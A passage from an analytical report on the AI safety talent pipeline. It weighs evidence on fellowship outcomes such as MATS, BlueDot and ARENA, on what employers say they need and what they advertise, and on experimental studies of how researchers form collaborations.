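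In all four cohorts with both groups, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish than those who didn't. They had more months of funded work, but MATS had also selected them for the extension, partly based on their research, so the table can't show how much the extra months contributed.

MATS also tested whether application data could have predicted who would publish. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in the four groups tested, so a fellow who published had scored higher than one who didn't about three times in four. Similar data predicted mentors' ratings less well in some cohorts, but the AUCs for publishing are probably too high because MATS tested each formula on the same people it had used to build it. One group also had only 21 people, and the margins of error run from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.97. For cohorts 6 to 8, the test also seems to leave out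 everyone who took the extension, including most of cohort 8.

In cohorts 8 and 9, the best single predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publications. People who have published tend to publish again, with or without a fellowship, so the publication rate partly reflects whom MATS admits.

### Courses and smaller programmes

BlueDot Impact has published the most informative figures for a course. According to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, it offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, and only 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 BlueDot searched for all 342 online and sent out a survey. It found that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36% (BlueDot gives 37%).

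BlueDot then checked the 105 newcomers' application forms. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claims only to have sped up their entry. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. In its conclusion, however, it counts all 20 as people who would not be in the field otherwise.

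The claim that BlueDot's course may have changed 20 people's plans is more modest and better than the headline claim. The course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each additional person working in the field, but £7,500 for each person whose plans the course may have changed. Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because ChatGPT came out between the course and the follow-up and could have changed people's plans by itself. BlueDot could check by finding out what the 108 applicants it turned down went on to do.

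ARENA follows its participants for a much shorter time. It surveyed the 27 people on its autumn 2025 bootcamp before the first day and again on the last. Their average confidence in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10, and in testing language models from 4.2 to 7.0. They guessed that learning the material alone would have taken nearly 11 weeks instead of four. These self-ratings may overstate the gains if people finishing an enjoyable course overrate what they learned. They may also understate them, because some participants told ARENA they had rated themselves too highly at the start, before they knew how much there was to learn.

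Four of the 27 had a confirmed full-time job in technical AI safety on the last day, including anyone continuing in an existing job. Another 23 answers on job plans came from people who were applying or meant to apply, with one person apparently in both groups. A last-day survey can't show how those applications turned out. When ARENA asked what people had gained most, 14 of the 26 who answered mentioned connections, 13 confidence and 11 skills. MATS alumni, who had done a longer programme and were surveyed longer after it ended, put skill first.

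ERA publishes no rate. Its *Alumni outcomes* page has 12 testimonials and lists 27 of more than 200 former fellows at places such as the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND, a research organisation. The list places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but her profile higher up the same page describes her as working on AI governance at Microsoft. The page shows applicants what kinds of job are possible, but not how likely they are to get one.

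Unusually, AI Safety Camp paid outsiders to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 participants from three camps so that their results wouldn't depend on who answered a survey. They identified people who did more safety research after the camp than before and judged, case by case, whether each would have succeeded anyway. They tentatively concluded that producing new researchers this way was slightly more valuable than funding a typical AI safety project, but warned that the answer depends heavily on one's views about AI safety and on how good the new researchers are.

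Holton and Yagudin were outsiders, but they disclose that the directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp. The larger weakness is that a career history shows little about the career a person would otherwise have had. Someone already interested in AI safety when they joined might have become more active over the following year anyway.

### Organisations that alumni founded

Headcounts give every alumnus equal weight, but some have a much larger effect than others. MATS claims that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 people. The number of start-ups is lower because some alumni co-founded the same one.

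Apollo Research, the best-known example, tests whether AI models will deceive people or work against their developers' intentions. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a former fellow who later became a mentor. MATS quotes him as saying that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

A founder knows a good deal about how his organisation came about, so his claim about Apollo is stronger evidence than a survey answer of "possibly". It is still a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and it appears in an advertisement. Even if he is right, Apollo's staff might have done similar tests at another organisation. Jesse Hoogland made a more limited claim about Timaeus, another organisation on MATS's list, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. He thought something like its research would probably have come about without MATS,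 but more than a year later.

If a few founders account for most of a fellowship's value, an average placement rate is a poor measure of it, because founding Apollo and taking a first junior job each count as one placement. Such a programme is also harder to evaluate fairly, because one or two people can determine whether a cohort looks successful.

### Fellows who join AI companies

A common objection to fellowships is that they train staff for the companies whose products safety researchers worry about. Safety research and general AI development require much the same skills. ARENA acknowledges that what it teaches applies to both, and it tries to select people who are likely to choose safety.

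When a reader asked how many fellows now worked on making AI more capable, Clay estimated that 4.5% of them, around 30 people, were at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. His is the only estimate across several programmes. MATS gave a similar figure in 2024, when 3.7% of the alumni it had surveyed said they worked on AI capabilities. One person had joined a company's capabilities team and moved to safety work as soon as they could.

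These numbers suggest that few fellows leave safety work, but each has a weakness. Some of Clay's 30 may work on policy or security, or may do safety research without mentioning it in their job title. Other people may have a safety title but spend much of their time making products more reliable and easier to sell. Alumni who had gone into capabilities work had an obvious reason not to reply to the MATS survey.

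Defenders of the fellowships add that some safety research needs access to the newest models, and that a company building dangerous systems should have good safety staff. These are reasons for fellows to join company safety teams, but they don't address the concern about the 4.5%. A better reply to that concern is that large AI companies can hire engineers from many other places, so a few dozen former fellows probably make little difference to the speed of development.

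The reader who had asked for the estimate pointed out that it can't show whether fellowships increase or reduce the number of people who join these companies. Some of the 30 might have joined without a fellowship, and other fellows might have joined if a fellowship had not steered them towards safety.

### How to measure the effect of a fellowship

None of these follow-ups includes rejected applicants, so none can measure how much the fellowships changed people's careers. The best way to estimate this would be to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed a place. The two groups are probably very similar, so if their careers then diverge, the fellowship is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Economists have used it to study start-up accelerators, which also pick small groups from many applicants.

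Some people turn down offers, and others get in from the waiting list, so the calculation has to allow for both:

effect = (difference in the share working in AI safety) ÷ (difference in the share who did the fellowship)

Suppose 70% of applicants just above the admission cutoff do the fellowship and 65% are working in AI safety 18 months later, while just below the cutoff 10% do the fellowship and 50% are working in the field. The estimated effect of doing the fellowship is the 15-point difference in the share working in AI safety divided by the 60-point difference in participation (15 ÷ 60), or 25 percentage points.

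MATS would have to choose the cutoff carefully. The mentors' rankings are more promising than the composite score that decided which applicants mentors saw in summer 2026. The rankings produced 126 offers and a waiting list of 63, and a researcher could compare the last people to receive offers in each stream with the first ones who didn't. A study at the composite-score cutoff would compare one group of rejected applicants with another, because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who passed it.

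A single cohort is too small to show modest differences between two groups. If about 60% of each group ended up in AI safety, a comparison of 63 people with 63 others would probably miss any effect smaller than about 24 percentage points. Five cohorts of that size, or several programmes pooling their records, would lower that limit to about 11 points.

The study would take little work, since programmes already hold the scores and many careers are public. The researcher should define success in advance, and whoever looks up applicants' careers should not know who got in. Applicants gave their data to apply for a place, so programmes may need their consent to use it in a study. Programmes could easily ask for this on future application forms.

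MATS's main aim is to get people into the field faster, so how soon fellows enter needs measuring as well as how many do. If 60 of 100 fellows each started a year earlier than they would have without it, the programme would have added 60 years of work without adding anyone to the field. Comparing how long the two groups took to find their first job would show this, but a single check several years later would not.

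A cut-off study also measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. Some organisers believe that most of a cohort's value comes from its best two or three members, who were never close to rejection. But those members are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the effect on them may be smaller than their achievements suggest. Rejected applicants will often have joined another programme, in which case the comparison measures what MATS adds over the next best option. That helps an applicant choose between offers, but it isn't what a funder needs to decide whether fellowships are worth having at all.

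A lottery would give clearer results. A programme could admit its strongest applicants as usual, then draw names for the last places among those it can't tell apart. The main obstacle at MATS is that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors might leave if they had to accept someone they had ranked lower. Results would also take 6 to 18 months or more, which seems a long time to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Losing a place by chance can also feel unfair, but this is the weakest objection if the programme explains the rules beforehand, because the order of applicants near the cutoff already depends largely on luck. The first two objections are good reasons to start by studying past records, which wouldn't affect admissions.

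None of the main programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, appears to have published a study of either kind. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, intends to follow up the applicants it rejects from its next cohort. Coefficient Giving has reportedly examined MATS's effect in detail but has not released the results.

Even a perfect lottery among fellowship applicants would not show how often employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. To find out, researchers would have to ask hiring managers who else they shortlisted and what they would have done without the person they hired.

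## What employers say they need, and what they advertise

The field is small. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 did technical research and 500 did governance, advocacy and other work. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other roles.

The author searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on safety. This method misses researchers whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations, including many academics, and a reader pointed out that Chinese groups were absent. Some of the guesses were wrong. The list had ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a staff member there would have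 counted about 18. It had 25 at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the governance of very advanced AI.

The field has probably grown less than the two totals suggest. Of the 489 people on the original non-technical list, about 290 are at organisations founded by 2022, which is nearly three times the estimate for that year. Some of those organisations have expanded since, but the earlier estimate probably missed people too.

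*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, reports that there is no reliable count of people working in the field for 2026. In April, Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering the field, wrote of "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles. They don't explain the researcher figure, which is several times the technical count from seven months earlier, so they may be defining "researcher" more broadly.

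They also expect about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, roughly twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. That total includes some people more than once, because they do more than one fellowship, and several of the programmes are part-time. Even so, there can't be a new job for each person. Technical staff grew by 21% a year according to the 2025 count, while a doubling from 300 to 600 in three years implies 26%. On a base of 600, those rates would create about 125 to 155 new posts a year, about the size of one MATS cohort. Replacing people who leave would add some more.

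### Three types of researcher

MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot have all asked employers who they want to hire. All three also train or advise job seekers, so they have some interest in finding shortages that their own services could fill. They mostly summarize what people said and rarely report how many said it.

The earliest of these studies is *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), for which yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, so not all the interviewees were employers.

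The study divides researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and open up new lines of research. Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, is one example. Iterators, such as Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, are strong experimenters who run many tests, learn from each result and quickly decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strength is managing people and projects or communicating. The types overlap, especially among experienced people.

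| Type of employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The company teams had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people who could work through it. Small organisations had often grown up around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second. When asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one employer said the ideas "would have to be really good". As organisations approached 20 staff, they began to need people who could manage projects and colleagues. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than companies or small non-profits did, particularly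 those who could relate today's language models to older work on AI.

MATS and similar programmes nonetheless had many applicants who hoped to be Connectors, according to yams and colleagues. Aspiring Connectors are hard to assess, since the interviewees mostly thought it took several experts weeks of conversation to recognise a good one. Iterators can show results much sooner. To compare two candidates of similar experience, yams and colleagues suggest that employers look at how many papers or code contributions each has produced, or how fast each finishes a programming test. The test now looks doubtful as a measure, because scores on it later had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of MATS fellows.

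### What changed between 2024 and 2026

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025 and published the results in 2026. John Teichman interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, and extended the study to governance, though with fewer interviews there.

Employers still wanted Iterators most. But a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day work on experiments. Employers also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially for people who could turn technical findings into policy.

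Some company teams told Teichman that their processes had "completely changed" in three years and that AI agents could now build entire features. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could spot badly designed code and send it back. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. If this is typical, automation makes it harder to get a first job, even though it makes programming easier.

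It is hard to say how much employers' views changed between the two studies, because the samples were different and neither study followed the same employers over time. The interest in Connectors is also a forecast, and the people interviewed in 2024 had not agreed about what they would need later. When a reader asked Teichman how well the 2024 report had held up, he said he hadn't formally checked but thought its three types still held while the emphasis was shifting.

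Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gives a similar account in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The episode's introduction attributes the change to the growth of organisations and to AI coding agents, which make it easier to do AI research without being a strong engineer. The interview adds little independent support, since Kidd worked on both MATS reports. On another podcast, Into AI Safety, he called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit for people trying to build up the field.

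Kairos and Constellation argue that the most severe shortage is outside research. They base this on two years of running programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They found that research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts might attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who met the core requirements. The hard posts to fill included programme managers, chiefs of staff, communications staff and founders. They published the argument to announce a three-month residency for such people, so figures from an independent source would help test it.

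### Doctorates, papers and experience

None of the three more recent studies lists a doctorate among the things employers asked for. According to MATS, employers gave the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one person put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

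A doctorate may still matter indirectly. Employers wanted researchers who could set an agenda and work without much supervision, and most people who do that today have a doctorate. But an employer who has seen a candidate work this way, for instance during a fellowship, may have little reason to ask for the degree.

Papers matter most for senior research posts. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a research lead as a recognised expert with publications and collaborations. BlueDot built its profiles by combining what different employers said, so no single employer necessarily requires everything in them. The managers it interviewed wanted people who could take charge of work immediately. Because few candidates have five years of experience in AI safety, the managers would accept someone with a strong record in another field who had thought seriously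 about AI risk.

The advice in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* is more encouraging. It comes from a 2025 survey of 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. Several thought that, outside technical AI research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be ready for a job. One to three years was also enough experience for policy work. The candidates they found hardest to hire included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

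These answers conflict less than they seem to, because BlueDot's profiles mostly describe people who would lead a team or a project, while the advice in the 80,000 Hours survey covers a range of jobs outside technical research. Both sources favour applicants whose work an employer can inspect. The leaders surveyed urged candidates to publish projects, blog posts and useful tools.

According to MATS, large companies divide technical safety work into jobs testing new ideas and jobs building those ideas into products. The product jobs require years of software experience, because a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so a fellowship is more likely to lead to a research job.

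In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government. Technically strong candidates often didn't know which agencies existed or how officials made policy, and employers doubted that reading alone could teach this. They recommended placements in congressional offices, think tanks or agencies over policy projects done in isolation.

### What employers advertise

Job advertisements are also incomplete evidence, but they don't depend on what employers choose to tell an interviewer. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising through their own recruitment systems on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to early-career applicants, and 46% had an explicitly senior title.

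Of the 69 posts, four were for early-career applicants and 32 had senior titles. Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research accounted for 51 of the 69, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026). If one of them had opened two internships that week, the early-career share would have risen by almost half.

The classification is also crude. A post counts as early-career if its title contains a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the advertisement asks for two years' experience or less. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains that a plain "Research Engineer" counts as neither junior nor senior. Almost half of the posts have neither kind of title, and some employers might consider a beginner for them. If all of them were open to beginners, the early-career share would be about 54%, so the true share is between 6% and 54%. It is probably nearer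 6%, since the 11 advertisements that gave a minimum level of experience asked for a median of four years. But 11 is a small sample, and employers who want experience are more likely to state a minimum.

"Senior" here includes directors, managers and chiefs of staff, so the 46% can't be used to measure the shortage of research supervisors.

A snapshot of job advertisements also overstates the share of posts that take a long time to fill. Suppose an employer hires 12 junior and 12 senior people a year, and takes one month to fill a junior post and four to fill a senior one. On an average day it advertises one junior post and four senior ones. Only 20% of its advertisements are for juniors, although juniors are half of its hires.

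The snapshot leaves out Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research because the software could not read their vacancy pages, and it doesn't cover universities. It also omits MATS, which wants to fill more than 40 full-time posts over the next year, according to MATS's *Recruiting Lead*. The site reports a similar early-career share at Anthropic and suggests that the pattern holds across the field, but this is weak support because most of Anthropic's vacancies have nothing to do with safety.

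Public lists also leave out jobs that employers fill without advertising. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the figures probably understate how hard it is for beginners to get in, because senior people often get jobs through their networks. But organisations also hire former fellows they already know, and may never advertise those junior posts.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that its job board listed an average of 63 AI posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Most were for junior and mid-career applicants, with fewer at the senior and entry levels. This pattern appears to differ from the 2026 snapshot, but 80,000 Hours defines "junior" as one to four years of experience, which would include the snapshot's typical minimum of four years.

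On this reading, both sources show few advertised jobs for complete beginners. They differ more on senior posts, possibly because of their dates, the employers they cover or the way each site labels jobs. 80,000 Hours picks its listings by hand and has become better at finding them, so some of the growth from 63 to 105 may come from better searching. It also hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but don't advertise for them.

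### Whether supervisors are the bottleneck

MATS attributes employers' selectiveness mainly to a shortage of senior people who can supervise. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire may still turn down promising people who would need training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but relies largely on the MATS report and BlueDot's interviews, and warns that most of the available information comes from a few organisations.

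MATS's figures on mentors seem inconsistent with the claim that senior researchers are too busy to supervise. For winter 2024–25, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted about 223 fellows, but it expected to have places for 80. By summer 2025, the number of would-be mentors had risen to 115.

MATS didn't want everyone who applied to be a mentor. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten, and MATS generally accepted those who scored seven or more, plus some between five and seven to keep a range of research areas. It ended up with 38 mentors. Some took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and even after trying to fill the gaps from its waiting list, MATS had 77 fellows, three short of its target. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) shows that it still headhunts mentors. Good mentors are evidently scarcer than willing ones, though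 MATS doesn't publish how many applicants scored below five.

Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. A mentor who gives each of two fellows an hour a week spends 24 hours on a 12-week programme, while a manager who gives one employee two hours a week spends about 90 hours a year, with no end date. MATS pays and houses the fellows, and its research managers do some of the supervision, which can include feedback on papers, according to MATS's *Research Manager*. An unsuitable fellow leaves when the programme ends, whereas an employer would have to find the salary and deal with an unsuitable employee.

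A surplus of mentors can therefore exist alongside a shortage of managers. This explanation is weakened, however, by the fact that most fellows who apply for a six- to 12-month extension get one, so many mentors seem able to supervise someone for most of a year. They may instead lack the money or the authority to hire. The interviews offer some support for this. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funds, and in the later interviews some large employers had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts.

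To find out whether money or supervision limits junior hiring more, MATS could ask would-be mentors whether they would take on a junior employee for two years if someone else paid the salary. If most agreed, money would be the tighter limit, and funders could create junior posts quickly. If most refused for lack of time, the case for a supervision shortage would be much stronger. Vacancy records could also help. Organisations short of supervisors should advertise more junior posts soon after they hire senior researchers, and extra funding alone should make little difference.

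The employers' proposals would mostly help them choose among juniors. They suggested a standard assessment from each fellow's mentor, and some wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship. Others complained that three months was already too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Neither the assessments nor the trials would directly produce more supervisors, though better selection might identify people who could become supervisors sooner.

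### Experienced people who try to move in

Most of the 18 experienced professionals in a recent set of interviews did not find it easy to move into the field, as might be expected if senior people are scarce. They had about 15 years of experience on average, in areas such as technology, law, government and communications, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change. Many had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and networking, and seven reached a point where they felt they could not keep going.

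One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Several were rejected with little or no explanation, so they could not tell whether they lacked a skill or had described their experience badly. The interviewers also roughly estimated the wasted effort. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the unsuccessful applicants spend a total of 1,996 hours. Even if only a tenth of the applications were serious, that would be about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

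Critics say much of this happens because employers prefer people they already know. In an earlier round of seven interviews and one written reply, the same interviewers found that a personal connection was the most reliable way into operations and management jobs. Some employers screened candidates by asking which events they had attended or whether they knew the community's vocabulary, which tests familiarity with the field more than ability. A public-health worker with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in government, recalled hearing from several people that former officials were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety.

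Employers are cautious partly because a poor hire does more damage in a team of ten than in a large company. Applications can also be a poor guide to ability. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advertisement suspiciously well, and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. At one organisation, several candidates with strong operations experience did badly in a work trial, while someone with a less obvious background did well.

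These interviews can't show how common either experience is. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, about problems with hiring, and people who had moved easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves. They also didn't separate those who had found a job from those who were still looking.

The two sides disagree most clearly about how long an outsider needs to learn the field. Several employers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most operations and management jobs, and one had hired someone with no AI safety experience who did so. Kairos and Constellation accept that finance, legal and personnel staff can usually come from outside. They think a programme manager in a small organisation needs much more background, because the job involves frequent decisions about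 the organisation's priorities. One author added that newcomers can take months to learn enough to make those decisions well, and that some never do.

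## How researchers build networks: practice and experiments

Employers in AI safety put most trust in recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate. After meeting researchers, a newcomer therefore also needs at least one of them to see the newcomer's work closely enough to describe it to someone else.

### Where researchers meet

Large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, include workshops on safety. A student with a workshop paper has a reason to go and something to discuss. Gleave's non-profit, FAR AI, organises smaller Alignment Workshops, and ILIAD is a conference on the mathematics and theory of alignment. Specialist meetings attract more potential collaborators, but a newcomer may find it easier to get into a big conference than a meeting whose organisers choose who comes.

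A student's conversation with a researcher beside a poster can lead to comments on a draft, and later perhaps to a joint experiment. The conversation alone isn't enough for the researcher to write a reference, because they have only heard the student talk about the work.

People who share an office have much more time to judge each other. Constellation runs one in Berkeley, where people from different organisations work side by side. Over lunch they hear about a stuck experiment or a possible vacancy, often before anyone has written about it. But anyone who wants to join has to get a desk and live nearby, so a shared office mostly helps people already partly in the field.

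University groups are much easier to join. Many run reading groups or introductory courses for students. The organisers are often students and can't vouch for anyone's research, though they may know a doctoral student who needs help with an experiment. Running a group for a year also gives organisers practice in managing a programme, a skill some employers find harder to hire for than research.

Researchers can also make contacts without travelling. Anyone can write on LessWrong, a public forum that many safety researchers read, and a careful criticism of a post may start a correspondence with its author. Contributing to an open-source project can do more to earn a reference, because a maintainer who has reviewed a newcomer's code several times knows whether it works and how the newcomer responds to correction.

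*Math for AI safety* offers mathematicians a similar way in by inviting readers to send solutions, corrections and new problems to a public repository. The first problem concerns programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will too. Each program can search only for proofs up to a certain length, and the problem is to find how high that limit must be for two of them to cooperate. The suggested first step is to write the search for two particular programs and record the smallest limit that works. A mathematician could do that and send in the result without ever having met a safety researcher.

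### A student with no contacts

Suppose a computer science student in Warsaw knows nobody in the field. She picks a recent paper that claims a small classifier can detect false answers from the numbers inside a language model. The model is free to download, so she can repeat the experiment on a rented computer.

The paper reports 90% accuracy for the classifier, and she gets 88%. She then tries it on questions about a different subject, where its accuracy is only 65%, against 50% for guessing. Before blaming the paper, she looks for a mistake of her own and notices that the false answers in the original data are longer than the true ones. A rule based only on length is right 80% of the time, so the classifier may have learned to detect long answers.

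She writes a two-page draft, puts her code online and, before publishing, sends the draft to the paper's first author, a doctoral student. In her message, she gives the result in three sentences and asks only whether the team ever tested answers of equal length. The author says they haven't and suggests how to build such a test. She runs it in two weeks, and they publish a short follow-up together.

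The author can now write her a useful reference because he knows that she can get someone else's experiment to work, that she suspected her own code first, and that she finishes what she agrees to do. He would not have learned any of this from a message asking him to be her mentor.

If he never replies, she can still publish the replication and submit it with a fellowship application. A replication that only confirms the paper would be less likely to start a conversation, but it would still show that she can do the work. Nobody knows how often such messages succeed, and the people who recommend sending them are usually those whose own messages worked.

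### Random rooms at Harvard

The same problem affects most advice about networking. Able and sociable people go to more events and would probably find collaborators anyway. The best evidence comes from cases in other sciences where chance decided who met.

In early 2012 Harvard offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Researchers who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening meetings. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms of 28 to 43 people. In each room, half the people stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the rest walked round, and then they swapped.

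The outcome was whether two people later applied for a grant together. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to do so than pairs who had come on the same night but sat in different rooms (0.28% versus 0.16%).

The impressive percentage comes from small numbers. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, about eight more than expected if the rooms had made no difference. In the basic comparison, the 95% margin of error just includes zero. The eight extra pairs include at most 16 people, so at most about one participant in 25 gained a partner.

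After the meetings, every participant received a booklet with everyone's contact details and posters, including those from the other rooms. If talking did help, it therefore gave participants something the booklet did not.

The meetings seem to have worked best for people with similar interests. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Having neighbouring posters made no detectable difference.

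The result would carry over to AI safety only if people had a reason to start working together soon after they met. At Harvard, every application needed at least two people, and the deadline was weeks away. A safety workshop that ended with a call for small joint grants would come close to these conditions, but a reception with no follow-up would not. The participants would also need projects of their own. Most participants at Harvard were faculty members, so students looking for a first project might gain less. The experiment also measured applications, some of which never become research.

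### A conference cancelled by a storm

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so researchers could later identify who would have met there.

Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, compared these people with participants in the three previous years. They made the same comparison for a similar political science conference in the Midwest, which had gone ahead that April. A change affecting political scientists in general should have shown up at both conferences, so a fall at only one of them was probably due to the storm. The data covered 17,467 academics.

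Across all the conferences, 15.6% of participants later wrote a new paper with someone else on the same programme. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, a relative fall of about 16%. A comparison of averages, without adjusting for differences between individuals, gives a fall of 1.6 points.

The cancellation mainly reduced collaboration between people at different institutions. Campos and colleagues found no clear fall in collaboration within institutions. In the full sample, the cancellation also roughly halved collaboration between people presenting on the same broad theme, but this result was weaker among participants who were certain to have attended.

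The number of papers people published did not fall detectably after the cancellation. Some political scientists probably found other coauthors, who may have been slightly worse matches. When people due to attend the cancelled meeting did publish together, their journals ranked five places lower on average than those of pairs whose conference took place.

A conference can also bring a paper to people's attention. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, De Leon and McQuillin (2018) studied the same cancellation using 29,000 articles. They estimated that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

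These findings should apply best to safety researchers who have few colleagues nearby. A doctoral student who is the only person in the department working on alignment depends on conferences much as the political scientists who lost collaborators at other universities did. Someone who works in a shared Berkeley office loses less by missing a conference, because they can talk to the same people at work.

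A safety conference would also have to matter as much to its field as the New Orleans meeting did to political science. That meeting was one of the two largest in the discipline, and most people on its programme had a paper to present. Safety researchers are spread across several smaller events. They also circulate much of their work online before any conference, so a talk may do less to make a paper known.

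### Two days with a mentor

The American Economic Association runs a two-day workshop for women who are junior economics professors. Participants work in groups of four or five with one or two senior economists from their own field. Each participant circulates a paper beforehand and gets about an hour of comments on it. The senior economists also hold panels on publishing, grants and tenure (a permanent academic post).

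Between 2004 and 2014, more eligible women applied than the workshop could take, so the organisers drew lots within each research field. Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, traced 365 of the applicants 4 to 14 years later. Of the 163 women who had lost the draw, 28 got into a later workshop, and the analysis used the original draw to account for this.

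Attending raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, against a sample average of 74%. It raised the chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 points, against an average of 12.6%. Participants were no more likely than the others to have tenure overall, but they had it more often at leading departments and less often at unranked ones.

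These are large effects for two days, so some caution is sensible. Ginther and colleagues tested nine career outcomes on a few hundred people, and the result for tenure-track jobs is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. Early results from the same trial looked even better. Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, found that the first group averaged three more publications than the control group after five years. The later follow-up of all six groups found an estimated 1.6 more publications before tenure. The two measures are not identical, but the later estimate is based on many more women.

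Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, studied a larger sample of 512 women and found that attending the workshop added about three co-authors per woman before tenure. Nearly all of these additional co-authors were people from outside the workshop. Ginther and Na had expected participants to find co-authors there, but only 20 of the 3,161 papers in the data came from collaborations between participants, or between a participant and a mentor.

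Ginther and Na conclude that the advice itself helped participants build networks and careers. Their data can't show which advice mattered, or how much of the benefit came from encouragement. Still, it would make sense for organisers who copy the workshop to keep the hour of detailed comments and the panels, and not to judge the event by how many participants write papers together.

Mentoring would have a similar effect in AI safety only if mentors knew things that newcomers can't easily find in writing. This is less certain than in economics because so much career advice on AI safety is already public, though that advice can't easily replace comments on a person's own draft. Newcomers would also need to be able to use what they learned. The economists already had doctorates, salaries and papers in progress, so their closest equivalent in AI safety is probably someone who has finished a fellowship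 and is trying to establish a research agenda.

A woman who gets a tenured post because of the workshop may displace another candidate, so the benefit to the field could be smaller than the benefit to participants.

### What co-authorship shows about AI safety

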